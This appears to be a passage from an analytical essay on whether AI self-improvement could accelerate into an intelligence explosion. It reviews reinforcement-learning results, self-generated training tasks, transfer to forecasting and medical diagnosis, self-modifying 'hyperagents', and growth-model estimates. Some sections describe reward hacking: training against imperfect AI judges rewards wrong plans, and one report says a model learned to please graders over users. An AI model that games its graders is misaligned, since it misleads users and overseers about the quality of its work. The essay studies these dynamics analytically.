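| Model | Base model | Ordinary training | With teacher's solutions |
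|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

Across three benchmarks, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, while training with the teacher's solutions raised it by 9.8. The models trained with a teacher solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed a problem 256 times. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can gain new abilities by learning from a stronger one. A frontier lab has no stronger model to use as a teacher, so its best available teacher is a team of copies that solves problems one copy cannot. The Lean and forum experiments suggest that such teams exist, but Cai and colleagues did not test one as a teacher.

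Most of these models are tiny by current standards. Tang and colleagues trained a model with a trillion weights and measured pass@1024 during training. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They conclude that training first gives the model new ways of reasoning and then makes them reliable. Size made a large difference. The trillion-weight model reached 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 training steps, while a version about a tenth as large reached only 72% after 5,200.

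Tang and colleagues also argue that retraining can never take a model beyond what it learned from text, because it cannot produce a technique missing from that text. Their experiment doesn't establish this. A plateau on one collection of problems, with attempts limited to 64,000 tokens, could also mean that the model had already learned all it could from those problems.

AlphaProof provides stronger evidence of new ability. The fully trained system solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 steps of search, and its earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more. If training had only made existing solutions easier to find, the earlier versions should have caught up with enough extra search. They might still have caught up with more search than DeepMind could run, but a lab would face the same limit. AlphaProof also trained on far more problems than any of the small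 models, and Lean checked every proof it learned from.

### Where new problems come from

As a model improves, fewer of its training problems remain useful. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the share of training problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. A model can learn little more from such problems. Critics of rapid self-improvement have long argued that progress stops once a system has mastered all its tasks, because it then gets no signal about how to become more intelligent.

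The usual answer is to add harder tasks. Tang and colleagues did so partway through training, and their model kept improving. They also found that simply collecting more problems is inefficient. About two thirds of their mathematics problems needed no more than 4,000 tokens to solve, and training on too many of these wasted computation and slowed learning. A lab therefore needs a steady supply of problems that its current model solves sometimes but not always.

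A model can write some of its own training problems. In Absolute Zero, which a team led from Tsinghua University published in 2025, one model both set the tasks and solved them, without human examples. It wrote short Python programs, and each task was to work out a program, its input or its output from the other two. Running the code showed whether an answer was right. To favor tasks near the limit of the model's ability, the method gave no reward for setting a task that the model always or never solved, and otherwise gave more the less often it succeeded. The reward was 0.875 for a task it solved once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one it solved seven times in eight.

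It is hard to keep a sound verifier as the tasks change. R-Zero, a successor from the same year, had one copy of a model write mathematics questions for another copy to answer. No program could check those answers, so the method treated the most common answer to each question as correct. As the questions got harder, the most common answer was wrong more often. *ReSyn* (2026) avoids this by generating each question together with a program that checks the answers. This works for puzzles whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. For example, a short program can check whether a school timetable has clashes even if it cannot produce a good timetable.

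AI labs also pay people to build training environments, such as a working copy of an online shop with a task to complete and a script that scores the result. These can teach a model office work that puzzles it writes for itself would not cover, but people have to design each environment and make sure that the model can't earn the reward without doing the task. Patel expects automated engineers to build vastly more environments, but a scoring script can still reward only what its author managed to specify. Lean, by contrast, can check a proof of any statement written in its language, however difficult.

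The form of the training problems matters as well as their number. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, with training on tasks that combine several. Models that practised the operations separately did not learn to combine them well, while those trained on combined tasks learned both the operations and how to combine them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed a third of the basic skills from a model's reinforcement learning. Restoring them one at a time did little for performance on longer problems, but including them in combined problems recovered much of the loss. If research ability consists largely of combining known techniques in new ways, a million short exercises are a poor substitute for long problems that require several techniques.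 Models are also most likely to fail long problems on every attempt.

### Going beyond human text

A more general objection is that language models learn to imitate people. Their training text contains nothing by anyone far more intelligent than the best human, so imitation should become unreliable beyond that level. One version of this argument, from before the first reasoning models, includes an estimate of the computation needed to go further. To become k times as capable, a model would need about k times as many weights and k times as much training text. An equally capable model would have to write that text, using k times as much computation per word, so the total computation would rise with k². If doubling a model's ability only doubles the available computing power, each doubling takes four times as much computation as the last and twice as long.

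Even plain text prediction doesn't necessarily limit a model to human ability, because text records what happened in the world as well as what people thought. To predict the result of an experiment before reading it, a model may need to understand the subject better than the scientists who ran the experiment did. Reinforcement learning with a verifier doesn't depend on imitation, since a proof checker such as Lean accepts any valid proof, whether or not a person could have written it. AlphaZero surpassed human players without training on any human games.

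The cost estimate is also less discouraging than it looks. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Meta trained Llama 3, a large open model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, about as much as 115 such runs would produce. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, those runs would cost about $750 million, which the largest labs could afford. Most of that text would be failed attempts, but training on solved problems doesn't require as much text as Llama 3's training did. AlphaProof improved by learning from the small part of its own output that Lean had checked.

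Recent results in mathematics refute the strong form of the objection. AI systems have solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the training text contained neither result because no person had found one. A model trained on human text can therefore go beyond what any human has written, at least where a verifier can confirm the result.

A weaker form of the claim, which is harder to dismiss, is that models can combine human ideas in new ways but the ideas themselves must already be in the text. The Navier–Stokes proof is compatible with this, since it builds on the layered solutions of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But most human proofs also build on earlier ones, so relying on other mathematicians' work does not distinguish the model from a very good human researcher.

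These results also don't show how much retraining contributed, because the models behind them had learned from more text than earlier models and had more computation to use on each problem. To measure the contribution of retraining, a lab could give the model from before reinforcement learning the same tools and many more attempts, and see whether it ever finds a proof. If its chance of success were one in a billion per attempt, no lab could run enough attempts to find out, and the difference between a new ability and an extremely unlikely old one would not matter in practice.

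## Whether skill on checkable problems carries over to other reasoning

To surpass people at reasoning in general, models would need to make gains on questions that Lean cannot check similar to those they have made in mathematics. For that to happen, either developers would have to build reliable verifiers for many more fields, or the skill that models gain on checkable problems would have to carry over to other problems by itself.

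### What success in mathematics implies

In 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a person can. Sanderson expected the medal to be just another benchmark. When they spoke again in 2026, after AI had won gold, Patel said Sanderson had been right.

Sanderson's explanation is that AI's ability is uneven even within mathematics. At the 2024 olympiad, a geometry program solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds using something close to brute force. The two combinatorics problems, which are more like puzzles, were much harder for AI. He says AI would have won gold that year if one of them had been a geometry problem.

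He also distinguishes two ways of solving a famous open problem. One is to connect existing fields. For example, the number theorist Hugh Montgomery derived a formula about the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis, and the physicist Freeman Dyson recognised it from the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei. They found the link because they happened to talk. A language model is trained on text about both subjects, so it could in principle find such links without a chance conversation.

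The other way is to build a new theory. Mathematicians had to develop the theories of elliptic curves and modular forms before anyone could ask the question that led to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Sanderson considered this quite different from what models were good at when he spoke. He thought neither kind of success would tell us much about office work, because a video editor needs different abilities from either.

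AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can verify the proof, but mathematicians have to read it to judge how much new theory it contains.

### Ideas that take decades to confirm

In the sciences, even a correct idea can look wrong for a long time. Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, with the mathematician, gives the solar system as an example. Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the planets move around the Sun in perfect circles, but his theory predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's ancient Earth-centred system. The predictions became clearly better only after 1609, when Johannes Kepler showed that the orbits are ellipses, and Isaac Newton did not explain why until 1687. Aristarchus had suggested a Sun-centred system in the third century BC, so confirmation took nearly two thousand years if we count from him.

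Suppose someone in 1550 had trained a model to propose theories of the planets, with a verifier that scored each theory on how well it predicted the planets' positions. Copernicus's theory would have scored below Ptolemy's, and training would have made the model less likely to propose theories like it. Some astronomers still preferred Copernicus's theory. Patel attributes its survival to judgement and rules of thumb that nobody understands well enough to write down, let alone turn into a training signal.

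Kepler's own work supports a more hopeful view. His first theory fitted the orbits between nested geometric solids and was off by about 10%. He spent years trying other relationships, many of them mystical, and checking them against Tycho Brahe's observations, which were ten times as precise as any before. Patel compares him to a language model set to produce very varied output. A model could also try odd relationships for the equivalent of twenty years if it had data as good as Brahe's to test them on.

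Tao agrees that Brahe deserves as much credit as Kepler, and doubts that coming up with hypotheses is still what holds science back. If he is right, AI systems that easily generate hypotheses would speed up a field only as far as somebody can test them. Researchers can use a good data set to confirm within seconds that a formula fits, but not to tell whether a theory that fits badly today will lead to a better one in sixty years.

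### Judges that accept wrong answers

When a field has no exact verifier, developers can have another model grade answers quickly, but the grader may be wrong. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 judged plans for Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. A program can check these plans exactly, so researchers could measure how often GPT-4 misjudged them. It rejected only 1 of 55 valid plans but accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones.

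A developer who trained a model on every plan this judge accepted would use 92 plans, 41% of them invalid. The invalid share would be higher on harder problems, where valid plans are rarer.

Random errors of this kind mostly weaken the training. A valid plan scores 0.98 on average with this judge and an invalid one 0.84, so the training still favours valid plans, but only about a seventh as strongly as with a perfect verifier. Systematic errors do more damage. If the judge always accepts plans that leave out one awkward step, those plans score 1.0, slightly more than valid ones. Training will then make them more and more common, so the measured score will rise while the plans get worse.

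GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones are surely better judges of block puzzles. But the same thing can happen on harder questions, even when experts wrote the answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very difficult academic questions, cites an audit which concluded that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. A model that answered all of those questions correctly would be marked wrong on nearly a third of them.

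Some users suspect that recent models have learned to please graders. TheZvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one blogger's impression and doesn't show what in the training caused the behaviour, but we would expect such behaviour from a model trained with an imperfect judge.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of whether skill carries over, because forecasters have to weigh incomplete evidence about politics, business and law, and a proof assistant can't help them. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems.

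On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave the actual outcome. A score of zero is a tie, and a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The table shows the average score for each round, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

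| Round | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Nearly all the bots' improvement came between the middle of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The questions change every round, so differences between neighbouring rounds mean little, but easier questions are unlikely to explain the gap's fall from 20 points to about 1.

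Two other comparisons give similar results. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with people who have outstanding records of prediction. Part of that benchmark shows forecasters the current price on a prediction market, which makes the results on those questions less informative. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they had been shown and that none demonstrably beat it, so a forecaster can do very well on those questions by copying the price, without using any judgement.

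It is less clear that the bots have caught up in judgement. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says AI's judgement is generally still worse than ours because models lack the feel for events that people get from living. But it argues that forecasting depends less on judgement than the writer used to think. People often rely on judgement because proper research would take too long, whereas a bot can do a week's research in half an hour. One of Preseen's bots read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters to learn about the Pope's travel plans for another.

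If this is right, AI can match human forecasters by doing more research to make up for weaker judgement. That would still count as doing the job as well as people. This approach would help less with choosing a research programme, where there may be no base rates to look up.

Forecasting is also easier to check than it seems. Every question eventually has an answer, and developers can test bots on past events instead of waiting for new ones. Hindustan Times explains that they can give a bot only the information available before an event, see what it predicts, change its instructions and run it again. A person who has learned the outcome can't forget it and repeat the test. Some of the progress may therefore come from practice on forecasting itself. Hindustan Times attributes much of the improvement to better general models, which supports carry-over, but the best systems also use special data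 and combine models from several developers.

### Medical diagnosis

Microsoft's study of diagnosis, published in Science in October 2026, compared its MAI-DxO system with general physicians. MAI-DxO directs several copies of a language model that play different members of a medical team. One keeps a list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The system starts with a short description of the patient and has to ask for everything else, as a doctor would.

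Microsoft's AI diagnostic orchestrator correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for the physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency department cases, which are closer to ordinary hospital work, it scored 80.3%, compared with 46.8% for the physicians. The physicians could look things up but worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that hospitals usually give such hard cases to specialists or teams, and the study included neither.

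The human score also depends on how researchers run the test. The Decoder's *Microsoft’s MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs* reports that 21 experienced physicians got only 19.9% right in a 2025 version of the study with the same 304 journal cases. In both versions, the patient existed only in writing, and a separate model released information from the case record when asked. In the 2025 version, that model also invented realistic results for any test the record did not mention.

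The reference diagnoses are another weak point. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected 13 of the diagnoses, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. Those cases may not have been typical, but if a similar share of the other reference diagnoses is wrong, a system that scores 80 to 85% may already be about as accurate as this test can measure.

Most of the ability comes from the underlying models. With only a short prompt, GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the hard cases by itself, and the simulated team added about four points and cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that GPT-5.5 gained more, rising from 72% to nearly 87%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, rising from 46.4% to nearly 69%. On the emergency cases the team made almost no difference, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with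 or without it.

So general-purpose models can outperform general physicians on written cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes a separate study in which o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, also outperformed physicians, including on real emergency cases. Training on mathematics and code may have helped these models with medicine, as Patel's argument implies, but their training also included a great deal of medical text before they learned to reason at length. To separate the two effects, a lab could further train a copy of a model on only mathematics and code, then measure how much better the copy becomes at diagnosis.

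### Easy questions that models get wrong

AI models can fail questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The first question in each family was included only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries.

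The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and across variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent questions all right only 89% of the time. About 73% of the wrong answers across the exam involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped far less than it did with text and symbols.

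These failures look less serious for the argument about copies than the headline suggests. Given four tries, the top models succeeded at least once in every family, so they have the necessary abilities but use them unreliably. The questions also have definite answers, and retraining is good at making occasional successes routine. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the leading models had made significant progress on the exam within six months. Still, the models' skill in mathematics, which is enough to help prove famous theorems, evidently did not make them reliable at reading a sign. Developers may have to find and fix many such gaps one at a time.

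### Judgement about what is new

Poor judgement about research is harder to train away, because no answer key exists. Anthropic reports such failures in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document that describes the model's tests. Mythos is the same model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer restrictions, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. In one exercise, which TheZvi quotes the results of at length, teams of experts used Mythos for 16 hours on open-ended scientific problems.

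Most participants said they could not have finished in the allotted time without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without its help would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that had little to do with the problem, overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work, and was poor at telling which technical details mattered.

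The exercise was small, and Anthropic notes that some of the teams' difficulties came from the software around the model. Still, the findings agree with the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues see between checkable and open-ended tasks. They are also relevant to a model that manages its own copies. If it mistakes small variations for new ideas, it could keep a thousand copies busy on them, and the copies would probably share its weakness. In formal mathematics, Lean would reject the false results but not the true ones that are not worth having.

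### Systems that rewrite how they improve

If skill does not carry over to a new field by itself, an AI system might still learn how to improve itself there. Researchers at Meta and several universities tried this with systems they call hyperagents. They built on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system in which a coding agent edits its own program, tests the result and adds it to an archive. New versions can start from any promising one in the archive, so a good idea is not lost when the first versions built on it fail.

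The earlier system depends on the fact that editing a program is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the coding tests also gets better at editing itself. Getting better at writing poetry, an example from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), would not help an agent edit itself. People had also written the step that decides what the agent should improve next, and the agent could not change it. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that the earlier system scored close to zero outside programming unless researchers adapted it by hand.

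A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements in one program, and the improving part can rewrite both. Its score on predicting whether an AI conference would accept a paper rose from 0.0 to 0.710, above the 0.630 of an established system that does not improve itself. Random guessing would score well above zero, so the first agent was presumably not giving usable answers, and some of the rise must come from fixing that. On designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

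Zhang and colleagues also tested whether hyperagents had become better at making improvements. They took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad problems. Within 50 rounds, these hyperagents produced an agent that scored 0.630 higher than the one they started with. Neither the unimproved hyperagent nor agents transferred from the earlier system made any gains in 50 rounds. The researchers then transferred the two parts of the hyperagent separately and confirmed that nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements.

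The skills that carried over were mostly good working practices. Without being told to, the hyperagents had built a memory that recorded lessons from earlier versions and a tracker that showed whether scores were rising. In paper review, one detected that it was accepting 94% of papers and corrected the problem. This seems similar to how a person who learns to keep careful records in one laboratory benefits from the habit in another.

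This is evidence that a system can improve its own method of improvement and use the better method in another field, but it is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion. The language model inside the hyperagent was frozen throughout, so the gains came from the program around it. Every task also came with a score, including paper review, where the score measured agreement with a conference's decisions rather than the quality of the papers. When transferred hyperagents continued improving on the new task, their median result was higher than that of hyperagents starting afresh, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues write that they have not yet shown improvement that accelerates itself. In preliminary tests, they also let the system choose which earlier versions to build on, and it did better than random choice but worse than a method people had designed.

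## When self-improvement would speed up, according to growth models

Even if every other step of the argument works, each round of self-improvement could take longer than the last. Researchers use growth models to work out when that would happen. Most of these models track only the quality of AI software, not how AI systems reason, remember or work in teams. They include two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find.

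### The condition for acceleration

Let S be software quality, measured so that S doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Let E be research effort, the amount of research going on at a given time. Economists who study innovation often use a formula like this one:

growth rate of S = c × E^λ × S^(−β)

The growth rate is the yearly percentage increase in S, and c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ describes how much the growth rate rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that a given effort produces.

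As long as people do the research, E depends on how many of them the labs hire. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S also doubles E, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to S (written ∝), and the formula becomes

growth rate of S ∝ S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as S rises only if λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, which researchers usually call r, measures the returns to research effort.

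Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses β = 1 and an assumed first doubling time of six months.

| λ | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17, 24 | 37 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | 2.9 years |

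With λ at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take about 7.7 times as long as the first one, or just under four years. In reality, growth would run into limits before then. Some research steps have to wait for the results of others, chips can only run so fast, and there is presumably some best possible software for a given set of chips. As S approached that software limit, r would fall below 1. The formula could still describe the years before that quite well, and nobody knows how far away the limit is.

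### Davidson and Eth's estimate for fixed hardware

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth applied this reasoning to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from when AI can do every task in AI research and development, and could therefore replace any remote research worker at a leading company. They hold the stock of chips constant from then on. A company could use its training chips to run copies of the new system, and these copies would soon do the work of millions of top researchers.

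The first such systems might be far less productive than that. If a system needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Davidson and Eth expect efficiency gains to remove this handicap fairly soon.

They define r as the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Most of their estimates come from Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers.

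| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Davidson and Eth trust the figure for image recognition most, although its uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. They got it by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

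Davidson and Eth then adjusted the estimates by judgement. They thought r might be up to twice as high because the data leave out gains from fine-tuning and better tools, and up to twice as high again because the data measure efficiency and largely miss new abilities. That gave a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing every year. The final range extends on both sides of 1, so the historical data can't settle whether self-improvement would speed up. They conclude that a software-driven explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed, and that nobody can be confident either way.

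Their work also shows that software could improve a great deal without an explosion. If full automation cuts the doubling time to one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months. That might be enough for AI to surpass human reasoning, since the systems would already match human researchers at the start. If r is 3 instead, the first doubling still takes a month, but the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

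### Ten times as fast in 17 months

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made a newer calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They took their figures for returns (r) from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which studied three areas of AI research. The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges were wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three areas.

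Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates for the three areas and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software makes training more efficient. After about eight and a half doublings, or roughly 17 months, the growth rate is ten times as high. AI would then improve as much in about five weeks as it does in a year at today's pace. The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research, and the result assumes that r stays at this level and nothing else slows progress.

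Naam attributes to them a figure of 2.6 for a doubling of research labour. Their paper doesn't state that figure, but it follows from their λ of 1.40, since 2^1.40 is about 2.6. They got λ by averaging published estimates, not by assuming a convenient value. But those estimates describe human researchers in a period of rapidly growing computing power, and applying them to copies of an AI assumes that the copies would do as well.

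A λ above 1 is unusual, because in the economic theory behind these models, duplicated work keeps λ at 1 or below. A fault in the data may explain it. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting published authors in each area. If useful work in neighbouring areas grew faster than the number of authors, they would have credited too much progress to each extra researcher.

If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just under 1 and progress would slow very gradually. If β were also low enough to keep r at about 1.39, progress would still speed up, but the tenfold increase would take about 23 months. The forecast therefore depends on the separate values of λ and β as well as their ratio.

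Chan and colleagues discuss several doubts of their own. The historical data mix the effects of better software and more computing power, which probably makes r look too high. Economists have also tested these models mainly on growth of a few percent a year. But most estimates ignore improvements outside pre-training, which would make r look too low.

The meaning of S is another problem. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, a company can run twice as many copies, but each copy is no smarter. If software becomes twice as efficient to train, the company can train a more capable system, but nobody knows how many extra researchers that is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that this, too, is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, although they point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability would matter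 more than the model assumes.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in AI capability from gains in efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Greater efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, while greater capability lets them do more kinds of work. The distinction matters most before full automation. If AI could run experiments but people still had to choose them, doubling the number of copies would not double research output, because the extra copies could not choose experiments.

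Tasks that AI cannot do might hold progress back for a long time, but they don't necessarily rule out an explosion. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which AI automates research on both software and chips. In that model, progress can still accelerate without limit if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. No one has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow everything else.

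### Whether experiments limit progress

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments, however many copies are proposing them. Economists would describe this by splitting research effort into computing power, K, and research labour, L. One common form is

E = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

With these exponents, a thousand times as much labour with the same computing power produces only ten times as much effort. If AI labour rises in proportion to S while K stays fixed, effort rises as S^(1/3), so λ in the condition for acceleration is divided by three.

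Ho and Whitfill examined this case. According to a computer-generated summary posted under their article, exponents like these cut the effective returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. Even their highest central estimate, 1.9, would fall to about 0.6. With Chan and colleagues' averages, each doubling would take about 46% longer than the last instead of 24% less time.

The limit could be stricter than in the formula above, where enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If every new idea needed its own large experiment, extra labour would add nothing once all the chips were busy.

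Davidson and Eth reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers learned to train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that level. K should then stand for the number of useful experiments, which would rise with S even if the company bought no more chips. If experiments and labour both doubled whenever S doubled, effort would also double, and the threefold cut would disappear.

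This reply works only if experiments can stay the same size while the best models grow. Suppose instead that a lab learns something useful only from experiments at least 1% as large as its biggest training run. When training becomes twice as efficient, the lab's biggest model effectively doubles in size, and its experiments must double too. Each experiment still takes the same share of the chips, so the lab can't run more of them. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow this way.

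There is evidence both that small experiments can predict the results of large ones and that they can mislead. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 accurately from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train it. But the transformer brings large gains when researchers train with a lot of computing power and relatively small gains when they use little, so a lab that tested it only on small models might have undervalued it.

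AI systems doing research might also use the available chips more efficiently. Davidson and Eth suggest that they could find mistakes in an experiment before running it, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and study each result in far more depth than people have time for. They could also concentrate on work that takes little computing power, such as improving prompts and the programs around a model. These methods are sensible, but each can save only a limited amount of computing power. For example, once a lab has stopped running badly designed experiments, it can't save any more that way.

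OpenAI warned in September 2026 that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast its experiments can run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a survey in which the company's researchers said what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

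If chips were the only limit, the researchers should not have been willing to give up any computing power to keep the agents. Their answers also suggest how much each input matters. If losing 30% of the computing power hurts as much as losing 40% of the staff, and effort follows a formula like the one above, the exponent on computing power is about 0.59, close to two thirds. But the questions were hypothetical and covered only modest changes, so the answers can't show what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold.

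Experiments on the research process would give better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. A lab could also measure whether its best recent ideas would have looked promising in tests at a thousandth of the scale of its largest model.

The assumption of fixed hardware also leaves out the chips that companies would keep buying, so Davidson and Eth consider an explosion more likely in reality than in their calculation. But new factories and data centres take years to build, so most of the extra chips would arrive too late to contribute to an acceleration that lasted only a few months.

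### Naam's five to ten times

Naam estimates that the feedback is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, based on data about how much AI already adds to research. He calls the estimate a tentative calibration and expects to revise it as better data come in.

Naam lists findings that help explain the estimate. Agents finish only short research tasks alone, and each gain takes more resources than the last. In addition, OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens per person as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

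A simple calculation from the last pair of numbers gives a result similar in size to Naam's. Experiments rose roughly as the tenth root of token use, since 124^0.1 is about 1.6. If we treat tokens as research effort and experiments as progress, λ is about 0.1. That makes r about 0.1 if β is 1, or 0.2 if β is 0.5, which is ten or five times too low for self-improvement to speed up. This calculation leaves out the rest of his evidence, but it shows why such data make the feedback look weak.

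The same numbers could also understate the feedback. According to Free Press Journal, the typical OpenAI researcher hardly used agents at the start of the year. People were still doing most of the work, so multiplying the agents' tiny contribution by 124 would multiply the whole research effort by less than 124. The number of experiments also depends on the supply of chips, and choosing better experiments can speed up progress without running more of them. But some of the extra experiments may have been less useful than the earlier ones, in which case their number overstates the gain.

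Like Thorstad, Naam expects diminishing returns to remain after full automation, which is a reasonable objection to the view that automation alone is enough to speed up self-improvement. But we can't infer how large λ will be under full automation from data on partial automation, because today's agents still spend much of their time waiting for people to check their work or tell them what to do next.

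Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for progress to sustain itself, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. To measure the gap accurately, outsiders would need to know how labs divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Labs publish very little of this, although they have begun to release other measures of how much AI speeds up their work.

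### How long each round takes

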